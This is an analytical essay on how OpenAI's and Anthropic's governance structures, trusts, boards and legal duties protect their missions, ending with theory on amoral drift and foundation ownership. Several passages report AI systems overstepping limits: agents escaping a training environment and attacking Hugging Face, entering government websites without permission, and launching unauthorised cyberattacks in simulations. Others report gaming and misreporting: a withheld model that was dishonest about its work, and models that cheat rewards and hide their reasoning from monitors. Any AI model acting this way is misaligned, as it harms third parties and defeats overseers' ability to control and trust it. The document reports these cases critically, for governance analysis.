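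The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and is separate from its ownership stake. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) also requires the Foundation's consent before the PBC changes its mission, sells most of its assets or creates other shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. Senior staff of the PBC must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year.

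These protections restrict the PBC more than they restrict the Foundation. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, which would also end most of the other rights. The attorney general would get advance notice but no explicit veto, and would have to go to court to stop the change.

That matters more because the agreements allow the two boards to overlap almost completely. They require only that, within a year, two of the Foundation's directors not sit on the PBC's board. A Foundation director who thinks the PBC is neglecting the mission must therefore usually persuade colleagues to overrule a decision they made themselves as PBC directors. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each.

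### The clause on safety and security

The strongest condition is the clause in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation that requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for applying this rule to models. It can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee what the memorandum calls an effective approval right over the PBC's actions on safety. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but he would not say whether it had ever used them to stop or change a release (*Who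 is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent).

The clause has two gaps. The memorandum does not define a safety or security issue. Releasing a model that might help terrorists make a weapon is clearly one. But directors could treat a decision to double spending on computing power, or to promise investors a new model every few months, as ordinary business, even though it may have more effect on how carefully OpenAI works.

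The other gap is in the mission itself, because a duty to ensure that AGI benefits humanity does not always favour caution. A director who believes that OpenAI is safer than its rivals can vote to speed up development for the sake of the mission, without considering the share price. This is the saviour premium in Tan's model, and the clause does not remove it.

Critics have paid more attention to the wording of the mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the statements year by year and found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the removal of "safely" to the restructuring. The removal looks bad, but its legal effect is probably small. The memorandum ties the PBC to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the clause on safety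 applies whether or not the mission summary includes the word.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had left the board in 2018, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had given money. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The case therefore did not settle how far a nonprofit's board may go in commercialising its work. The memorandum with California also leaves the question open, because its terms do not affect anyone's rights in other litigation.

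The trial did reveal information about the directors' outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website on which critics graded OpenAI a year after its deal with the attorneys general, draws on this evidence. It lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. Altman also had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. Owning part of a supplier does not prove that OpenAI got a bad bargain, but a mission-led board should be able to police such conflicts. The voting rule OpenAI announced in 2019 covered stakes in OpenAI, not in its suppliers. Under the 2025 agreement, a majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent.

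### The first year under the new structure

The Foundation appointed Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second separate director. He joined both the board and the Safety and Security Committee. He had previously worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later for the American government. In his statement, he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doubts that any company, including OpenAI, is on course to make this risk acceptable.

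Christiano's appointment is a point in OpenAI's favour, since a company that wanted a docile committee would hardly have chosen him. *OpenAI Report Card* describes it as the bare minimum, and as public relations after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The critics are right that the numbers are against him, since only Christiano and Kolter, of the 11 directors, do not also sit on the PBC's board, and the other nine can outvote them. Those nine include the two bankers who joined in July. Christiano and Kolter have more influence on the committee, which had four members in late 2025 and can halt a release. Christiano asks people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

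Some of the critics' other charges need qualifying. They complain that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but by their own account the closures span roughly two years, and OpenAI had already disbanded two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. They also write that the California memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but it has no such clause. It does entitle the Foundation to reasonable use of the PBC's employees and technology free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs. The Foundation would therefore be partly to blame if the committee lacked staff. The critics reasonably doubt that a handful of part-time directors can oversee a company of this size. The Hugging Face attack supports that doubt, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed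 training environment without anyone noticing.

OpenAI argues that it responded by slowing down. In *Path to Astra*, it says that it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the attack while it tightened network controls, monitoring and its standards for alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, once new requirements were in place. Within a month, after further incidents had come to light, it again stopped training its most advanced models. The pauses delayed OpenAI's work, but the need for a second one suggests that the first safeguards were not enough.

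### The release that OpenAI withdrew

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, summarised by the Greek news site Reporter (2026). The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up but more inclined to exceed its limits.

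NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision as a delay, while Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) describes it as a cancellation. Both are partly right. OpenAI dropped this version, but Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it intends to build later versions on the same base model.

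Public accounts name only the company as having made the decision. Jain gave the reasons, and NPR reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. Neither her published remarks nor the news reports mention the Safety and Security Committee, either board or the clause that makes the mission the only consideration. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government required it.

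The committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so it may have played an undisclosed part. But the clause applies to directors and committee members, not to the employees who test models. If managers concluded that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed OpenAI's own standards, they could have stopped the release without involving anyone bound by the clause. On the public evidence, OpenAI's internal testing stopped the release, and there is no sign that the nonprofit's legal powers played a role.

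A company that cared only about profit could also have made this decision. It was awkward because it came the day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But an agent that misreports its own work is a poor product, and businesses might have sued over the damage it did. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny. On the same day, it apologised for its handling of an incident in which its agents had entered Australian government websites without permission, and its president was due at the White House the next day with other AI executives.

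Toner, interviewed for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), thought the decision was good but asked whether the public could trust any company to weigh such risks properly with a competitor close behind. Jackson argued that private companies should not make these decisions at all. He pointed to GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. On the day OpenAI withdrew the newer model, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had launched unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would have cost OpenAI existing revenue, and would have been a much harder test of a board that is not allowed to consider money.

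## Can a trust keep Anthropic to its mission as a listed company?

While OpenAI's board was trying to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had written most of the Charter. They gave the trustees who guard Anthropic's mission a say in who sits on the board, but no power to run the business or dismiss employees.

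The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had talked to Anthropic while it was working on the structure, was less sure than Israel. She said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a repeat, with directors chosen by the guardians turning against the chief executive. Anthropic changed the structure before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The changes make that less likely, but they also make it harder for the guardians to restrain the company.

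### The trust before the offering

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, whose legal task is to make sure that Anthropic strikes the balance the law requires of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021, then spent two years having lawyers look for weaknesses in it.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. One of the original five was Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board. The trustees now include Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October 2026, according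 to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

In late 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and it was due to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic planned this increase because it thought a young company works best when it answers to few people, and needs more checks once its products affect more of society. Investors had their own board seat, and the founders had no special votes.

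### Five kinds of share

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and trading began on November 19. The figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) imply that the company raised about $79 billion before fees. It now has five share classes, which separate voting rights from financial stakes.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
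| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors, with a restriction on one seat | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

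Classes F and T each consist of a single share. The Class F share, or founder share, was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared Anthropic's seven drafts of its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and found no such share in the first. The founder share matters because the founders own little of the company. Amodei owns about 2%, according to The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*.

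Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If a departure or abstention leaves them tied, the Class F vote is cast in proportion to everyone else's. The 50.1% stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues, so the company can keep raising money without the founders losing control. Their control has no fixed end date. But if fewer than three of them remain members for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Classes F and E disappear, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

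### Who controls the board

Press reports disagree about whether the trust controls a majority of the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters story about a September draft, says the trust controls four of the seven seats. The other three directors are Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president and the board's chair), and one more person. Holders of Class A and Class F shares, voting together, elect those three, so the founders can choose them.

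The later filing changes the answer by restricting the trust's control over one director. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, describes the same restriction in DT Next's *Corporate experiment*.

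The trust formally elects a majority of the board, but neither it nor the founders can choose or remove a majority alone. If the trust's three directors and the founders' three disagree, the seventh director decides, and neither side can replace that director without the other's agreement.

The founders' place on the committee depends on an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's formal majority therefore helped the founders get a say over the seat that the majority depends on.

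### Who could delay a profitable model?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $10 billion over the next six months, and some of its staff want to spend those months testing it.

If the founders agree with them, the delay is fairly secure. Amodei can order it as chief executive. Angry shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't elect directors who would reverse the decision. They could sue, but Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh more than returns, and Anthropic had warned buyers that it might delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit notes. (People whom the model might harm can't sue in this way unless they own enough shares.) Only the board could overrule Amodei, and the founders' three directors would presumably support him, so the trust's three directors and the seventh would all have to vote against him.

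Suppose the founders want to release the model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees can advise the company's leaders, but they can't order a delay or dismiss Amodei, the chief executive. Either step takes four directors. If the trust's three directors and the seventh agree, the board can stop the release and replace Amodei if he refuses to comply.

If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees lose. They can replace their own three directors, but that gains them no votes, and the nominating committee can refuse to let them remove the seventh. If the seventh seat is empty, a vote to delay the model would probably tie three to three and fail, so the release would go ahead. The trustees may not have the votes of all three of their own directors, because directors use their own judgement once elected. By the time the trustees had replaced a director who disagreed,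 the model could already be on sale.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point, for much the same reasons. The structure can protect a delay the founders want much better than it can force one on them.

The founders may restrain one another, though. If Amodei wanted to release the model and four of the other founders did not, those four could vote him and his allies off the board. That is a stronger check than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power alone. But the seven founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI together, so they are less likely to disagree than seven people chosen separately.

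### Protection from a buyer

The structure is strongest against a takeover. Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it. A public benefit corporation's directors, by contrast, can consider what a buyer would do with the company.

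Anthropic's share classes add a second barrier to a takeover. A buyer of every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director without the founders. If the founders' special share ends, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups and replace one group at a time, so a buyer would need more than one election to take over the board.

This protection is valuable if the founders and trustees are more careful than a likely buyer, but it also protects them if they are not. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders can't change the result of an election "regardless of how they vote".

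### What the founders and trustees stand to gain

The trustees own no Anthropic stock, and the trust's share pays nothing and can't be sold, so the trustees don't profit if the company releases a dangerous model early.

The founders have a stake, but each has pledged to give 80% of it to charity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which come to about $141 billion at the offer price, including some stock options. If they keep their pledges, they will still have about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each, which is plenty of reason to care about the share price. The pledge may also reduce the incentive by less than 80%, because a founder who wants to cure diseases or fund safety research has more to give when the shares go up.

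The trustees are financially independent, but they are not independent of one another or of the board that picked the first five. A trustee who displeases the other four can lose the post within a year. No outside official has a role like that of the attorneys general who made OpenAI change its plans.

The trustees' expertise is another weak point. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would draw on expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Bernanke's experience of financial crises may well help him decide when to interfere with a powerful company. But trustees who can't judge a model's dangers for themselves have to rely on outside advisers or on the managers they are supposed to check.

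### Changing the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it possible to amend. The trustees can agree to changes with the board or with the other stockholders. Under the 2023 rules, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. This override is a sensible precaution against foolish or corrupt trustees, but it also lets the people whom the trust restrains weaken it.

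Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. If so, employees who will keep less of the money for themselves get more votes. But they also work for the founders, and many probably trust the founders more than they trust a former central banker.

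Fried thinks the changes before the offering "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. The power the trust lost went to the founders, not to outside investors. Someone who mainly fears pressure from Wall Street can therefore see the new structure as stronger than the old one, but it is weaker for anyone who worries that the founders will misjudge a risk or feel they have to keep up with OpenAI.

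### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was unusually frank in its filing about putting its mission before returns. It warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of the shares. As an example, it said it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. It also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

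Anthropic also warned investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and that a catastrophic accident might do more damage than any insurance would cover. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a further warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

These statements make it harder for investors to complain later that Anthropic misled them, but they don't oblige Anthropic to sacrifice anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company also said it could not assure investors that it would achieve its purpose. Anthropic has a lot of freedom to decide what benefits humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they may not ask the right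 questions about it.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company in the same document, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He says Anthropic also tells investors there that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. As at OpenAI, a director could believe this and vote for faster development as a way to serve the mission.

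### The cost of waiting

Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $500 billion on computing, and much of it is due whether or not the company uses the machines. It owes Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion. Amazon and Google can't vote in elections with their Class N shares, but Anthropic still has to pay them. Even if Anthropic could spread the $500 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay almost $1 billion a week.

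Anthropic can currently afford to delay one model by six months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the money from the offering, and its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Its older models would also still bring in money during the delay. A long pause would be much harder, because many customers have no long-term contract and could move to a rival with a better model, while Anthropic would still have to pay for computing. Votes that investors cannot outnumber would not relieve this financial pressure.

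### What has been tested

Investors bought about $81 billion of shares in the offering after Anthropic had told them that it might put its mission first and that they would have no control. Socially minded governance therefore did not stop Anthropic from raising more money than a nonprofit could. But these investors were not like the patient funders in Gans's model, who want only their money back. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told DT Next that investment managers had called him repeatedly before the offering but asked few questions about governance. Perhaps they accepted the mission because they did not expect it to cost them much.

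Anthropic's leaders have also shown that they will give up some revenue, most clearly when they held back Mythos. This is evidence about the founders' intentions, but it is little evidence about the trust, because they acted voluntarily. There is no public sign that the trustees have ever removed a director or stopped a decision the founders wanted. No court has had to decide whether Anthropic's directors gave the public benefit too much or too little weight.

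The trust may soon face a harder case. On November 24, five days after trading began, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the more than two dozen people Axios spoke to described models that cheat to earn rewards in training and hide their real reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit first.

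Two dozen people are too few to show how common these doubts are, since Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees. But their doubts are evidence that some people close to the models see a conflict between safety and the companies' plans. Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*) and pointed to its decision to delay pretraining a recent model (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*). Both statements came from management, and neither company described any action by its board or trustees.

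Employees were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use, though Anthropic itself said this would not make them safe. A model used only in Anthropic's own research can still escape or help build a more dangerous successor. To prevent that, the part-time trustees would have to interfere in Anthropic's daily work, which is harder than objecting to a product launch. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

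The employees might matter more than the trust's formal powers. OpenAI's staff defeated the board by threatening to leave with Altman. If enough of Anthropic's researchers refused to train or release a model that the trustees also thought unsafe, the founders would struggle to go ahead, whatever the seventh director thought. But the employees own shares too, and they would have to know that the trustees had objected.

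## Why do companies drift from a social mission, and who can stop them?

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's special shares both guard against investors who would trade the mission for money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offer a theory of why investors do this even when most of them care about the mission. They call the result amoral drift, the tendency of publicly traded companies to shed social commitments under market pressure.

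### How decent shareholders sell out

Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shareholders, and each would give up $100 to stop it from doing some harm. A bidder plans to do the harm because it is profitable, and offers each shareholder $1 more than she would get by keeping her shares. Her choice has perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. If she cares about the harm only as far as she is responsible for it, she counts it as a loss of 10 cents, so she sells for the extra dollar. The others reason the same way, and together they allow the harm for $1,000, even though they would have given up $100,000 to prevent it.

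Shareholders would probably reject the same plan in a vote. One shareholder is no more likely to decide a vote than a bid. But if she sells to the bidder, she gets the dollar whatever the others do, while in a vote she gets it only if the plan passes. Her vote matters only if it decides the outcome, and then she is choosing whether to accept $1 in exchange for a harm she would pay $100 to avoid. This is why Hart and Zingales want companies to put social questions to a shareholder vote.

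The theory assumes that shareholders take a particular view of responsibility. According to ProMarket, they would not drift in this way if they followed Immanuel Kant's rule and acted only as they would want everyone to act.

Takeovers also push companies only toward profit. In an example from Hart and Zingales, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. Society is $10 better off if the company stays clean, and a shareholder who gives a dollar of pollution more than five-sixths of the weight of a dollar of profit would vote for that. But someone who bought the dirty company to clean it up would pay $150 for a business that would then be worth $100. A profit-seeker, however, could make money by buying the clean company and letting it pollute.

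Hart and Zingales accept that hostile takeovers are a smaller threat than they once were. American law now makes it hard to punish shareholders who refuse to sell, and poison pill defences in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. The remaining pressure comes from directors who believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price, a belief Hart and Zingales think is mistaken.

Competition can also reduce the profit a company gives up by avoiding harm. Suppose a company can make 10 units at a cost of 6 each by a dirty method or 8 each by a clean one. At a price of 10, using the clean method means giving up 20 of its 40 in profit. If competition pushes the price down to 7, the clean method loses money and the company has to close to avoid doing harm, but closing means giving up only 10. Shareholders might find that easier to accept. The argument fails if a dirty rival takes over the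 customers and does the same damage. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is then acceptable for the company to do the harm first. AI developers who say that a less careful company would replace them imply that it is.

### The pull from employees and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built their defences against the wrong people. When they designed their structures, both companies had "superstakeholders" (employees and suppliers who owned large stakes and could cripple the company by leaving) but no dispersed public shareholders.

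Owning shares can make an employee want the company to take more risk. Suppose a cautious plan would leave an engineer's shares worth $1 million, while a bold plan has an even chance of making them worth $3 million or nothing. The bold plan is worth $1.5 million to her on average. A colleague who is paid only a salary gains nothing if the bold plan succeeds and may lose his job if it fails. Skilled AI engineers can also find new work quickly, so the company's failure would hurt them less than it would hurt most people.

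Employees and investors had a lot of money at stake in OpenAI. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. In the days between Sam Altman's firing and his return, outside investors considered valuing their shares at zero. Microsoft also had power over OpenAI as its main supplier of computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* goes further and describes OpenAI as a Microsoft satellite from 2019 onwards.

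The chapter describes its account of Altman's return as partly speculative. Employees had reasons besides money to support him, such as loyalty, and nobody can tell from the letter they signed how much each mattered.

Since then, some employees have pushed the other way. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies organised an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to slow development. It drew more than 1,300 signatures, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* notes that some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with parts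 of what he said.

This shows that owning shares does not determine what people think. But an employee risks little by asking for a slowdown that would apply to every company, because their own employer would not fall behind. It would be stronger evidence against the superstakeholder theory if a large group of staff threatened to leave unless their company slowed down alone.

As one way to weaken the pull away from the social mission, the chapter considers paying people in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. A board that was already drifting could not be trusted to measure safety, so the chapter suggests an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. Timing is a harder problem, because such awards usually pay out after three years, while the damage from today's research may appear much later.

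The other option is to borrow money on unusual terms and pay people in cash. A company would not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met its social goals. Another kind of debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, shrinking everyone else's stake. Both would make drift expensive for the people who profit from it. But a bond that pays nothing back when the company meets its goals is close to a donation, and OpenAI had already found that donations fell far short.

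### Who can enforce the mission?

If the pressure comes from inside and outside at once, a mission needs somebody with the power and the motive to defend it.

| Who | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Decide how to balance the mission against profit | They face the pressure themselves |
| State attorneys general | Take a nonprofit's directors to court | Delaware's PBC law gives them no role |
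| Anthropic's trustees | Elect and replace some directors | Those who can sue them mostly want profit |
| Stockholders of a PBC | Sue directors who fail to balance the three interests | Courts defer to directors |

Attorneys general have the best record of stopping this drift, since they made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control. But their power came from the nonprofit, and they have much less power over a company founded as a public benefit corporation (PBC).

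The people a PBC is supposed to benefit can't sue it. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit with the public benefit, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, for a company listed on a stock exchange, at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Going public therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over the mission. OpenAI is not listed, and 2% of it was worth about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation. Anyone suing to make the board give the mission more weight would need to join with shareholders who held about that much stock and thought the board was doing too much to raise its value. At Anthropic, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at the offer price, which a campaign group or a few wealthy individuals could afford. Lévesque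 (2026), in *Coming Soon*, expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to help activists, partly because securities law makes listed companies more accountable.

Stockholders would have to find evidence first. A PBC must report to them on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses the goals and the standards for measuring them. The law doesn't require the company to publish the report, and CNA notes that it doesn't require an independent audit either.

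Anthropic's trustees are better informed than OpenAI's old board was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which Anthropic's leaders tell the board and the trust about a decision to deploy a model before going ahead. The trust also receives reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The study gave Anthropic 75% for having oversight bodies besides its board, but the score is based on company documents, so it can't show whether anyone uses the information.

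If the trustees neglected their job, few people could do anything about it. Anthropic's lawyers have said publicly that the company can sue them, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes this as odd, because stockholders might sue trustees who damaged the business but would be unlikely to sue trustees who failed to stop a dangerous but profitable model.

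Guardians can also go wrong by doing too much. Jesse Fried and his Harvard colleague Idan Reiter, whose paper EIN Presswire summarises, found only one earlier case of self-appointed guardians who could overrule investors in this way. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestments by several American states followed. A year later Unilever gave the manufacturer what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

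Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's board in 2023 in the same category. In both cases the guardians had a legal right to act but misjudged how everyone else would respond. Two failures are not enough to condemn the idea, and a dispute over ice cream sales has little in common with a decision about a dangerous model.

### Why courts defer to directors

Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally refuse to second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Courts have even less basis for reviewing a decision that involves a social purpose. A judge can't calculate whether the board of a public benefit corporation gave humanity too little weight, because the corporation's three interests have no fixed weights.

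Delaware's PBC law gives directors extra protection. A director meets the duty to balance if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. If directors without a conflict fail to balance, the law normally does not treat the failure as bad faith, which makes it hard to win damages from them personally.

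Suppose the board of an AI company organized as a public benefit corporation (PBC) hears that a new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, discusses the report for an afternoon, and approves the release because the company needs the revenue. A stockholder who sued would probably lose, because the board informed itself, its members had no conflicts of interest, and many sensible people in the industry accept risks of that size. A board that refused to release the model would have the same protection. Directors of ordinary companies already have much of this freedom under the business judgment rule, so some scholars consider the PBC form nearly redundant.

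The first Delaware ruling on these duties, in July 2026, involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower was running short of the $17 million in cash that the terms of its own debt required it to hold. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered a rescue that could raise their stake to about 85%. The deal would let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, when investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Owners of more than half the stock demanded a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

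Under the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided that PBC directors can't have such a duty, because the law requires them to weigh other interests against the price. He then dismissed the case. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They complained only that it had not looked hard enough for a better offer, and said nothing specific about how it had considered the students or the company's mission.

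The ruling removes the legal excuse for one of the main pressures toward amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe, because a PBC's directors can no longer claim that the law forces them to sell to the highest bidder. But they are still free to take the highest bid. The ruling also came at an early stage of a case in which the stockholders had conceded a great deal, and a higher court may disagree. Cook left open whether judges should look more closely at how a PBC's board balanced the three interests when it sells control. No court has yet heard a case from stockholders who wanted the board to give more weight to the mission and less to money.

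### Companies owned by foundations

Hart and Zingales also mention protecting a mission by giving a large block of shares to a charitable foundation and letting the founder choose its first board. The Danish brewer Carlsberg, Bosch in Germany and Tata in India have such owners. The arrangement is most common in northern Europe, especially Denmark, which has enough of these companies for statistical research.

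In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, carried less debt and survived longer. They also scored higher on the study's index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Steen Thomsen, who led the wider research project, said in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* that the biggest surprise was a lifespan five times as long as that of other types of company.

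Some of that gap may have nothing to do with the foundations. A founder has little reason to set up a perpetual owner for a business that is about to fail, so the companies that have one were probably healthier already. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, also had an interest in the findings and helped pay for the research. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) left this funding out of the original article and later disclosed it in *Corrigendum*.

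The larger difficulty is that the study measured how long companies survive and how patiently they treat their managers, and a company can do well on both while doing great damage to outsiders. These foundations exist above all to preserve a business, whereas an AI developer's guardians might have to stop a product or even close the company because the mission required it. OpenAI's old board was willing to consider closing the company, but a typical Danish foundation would break its own charter if it did so.

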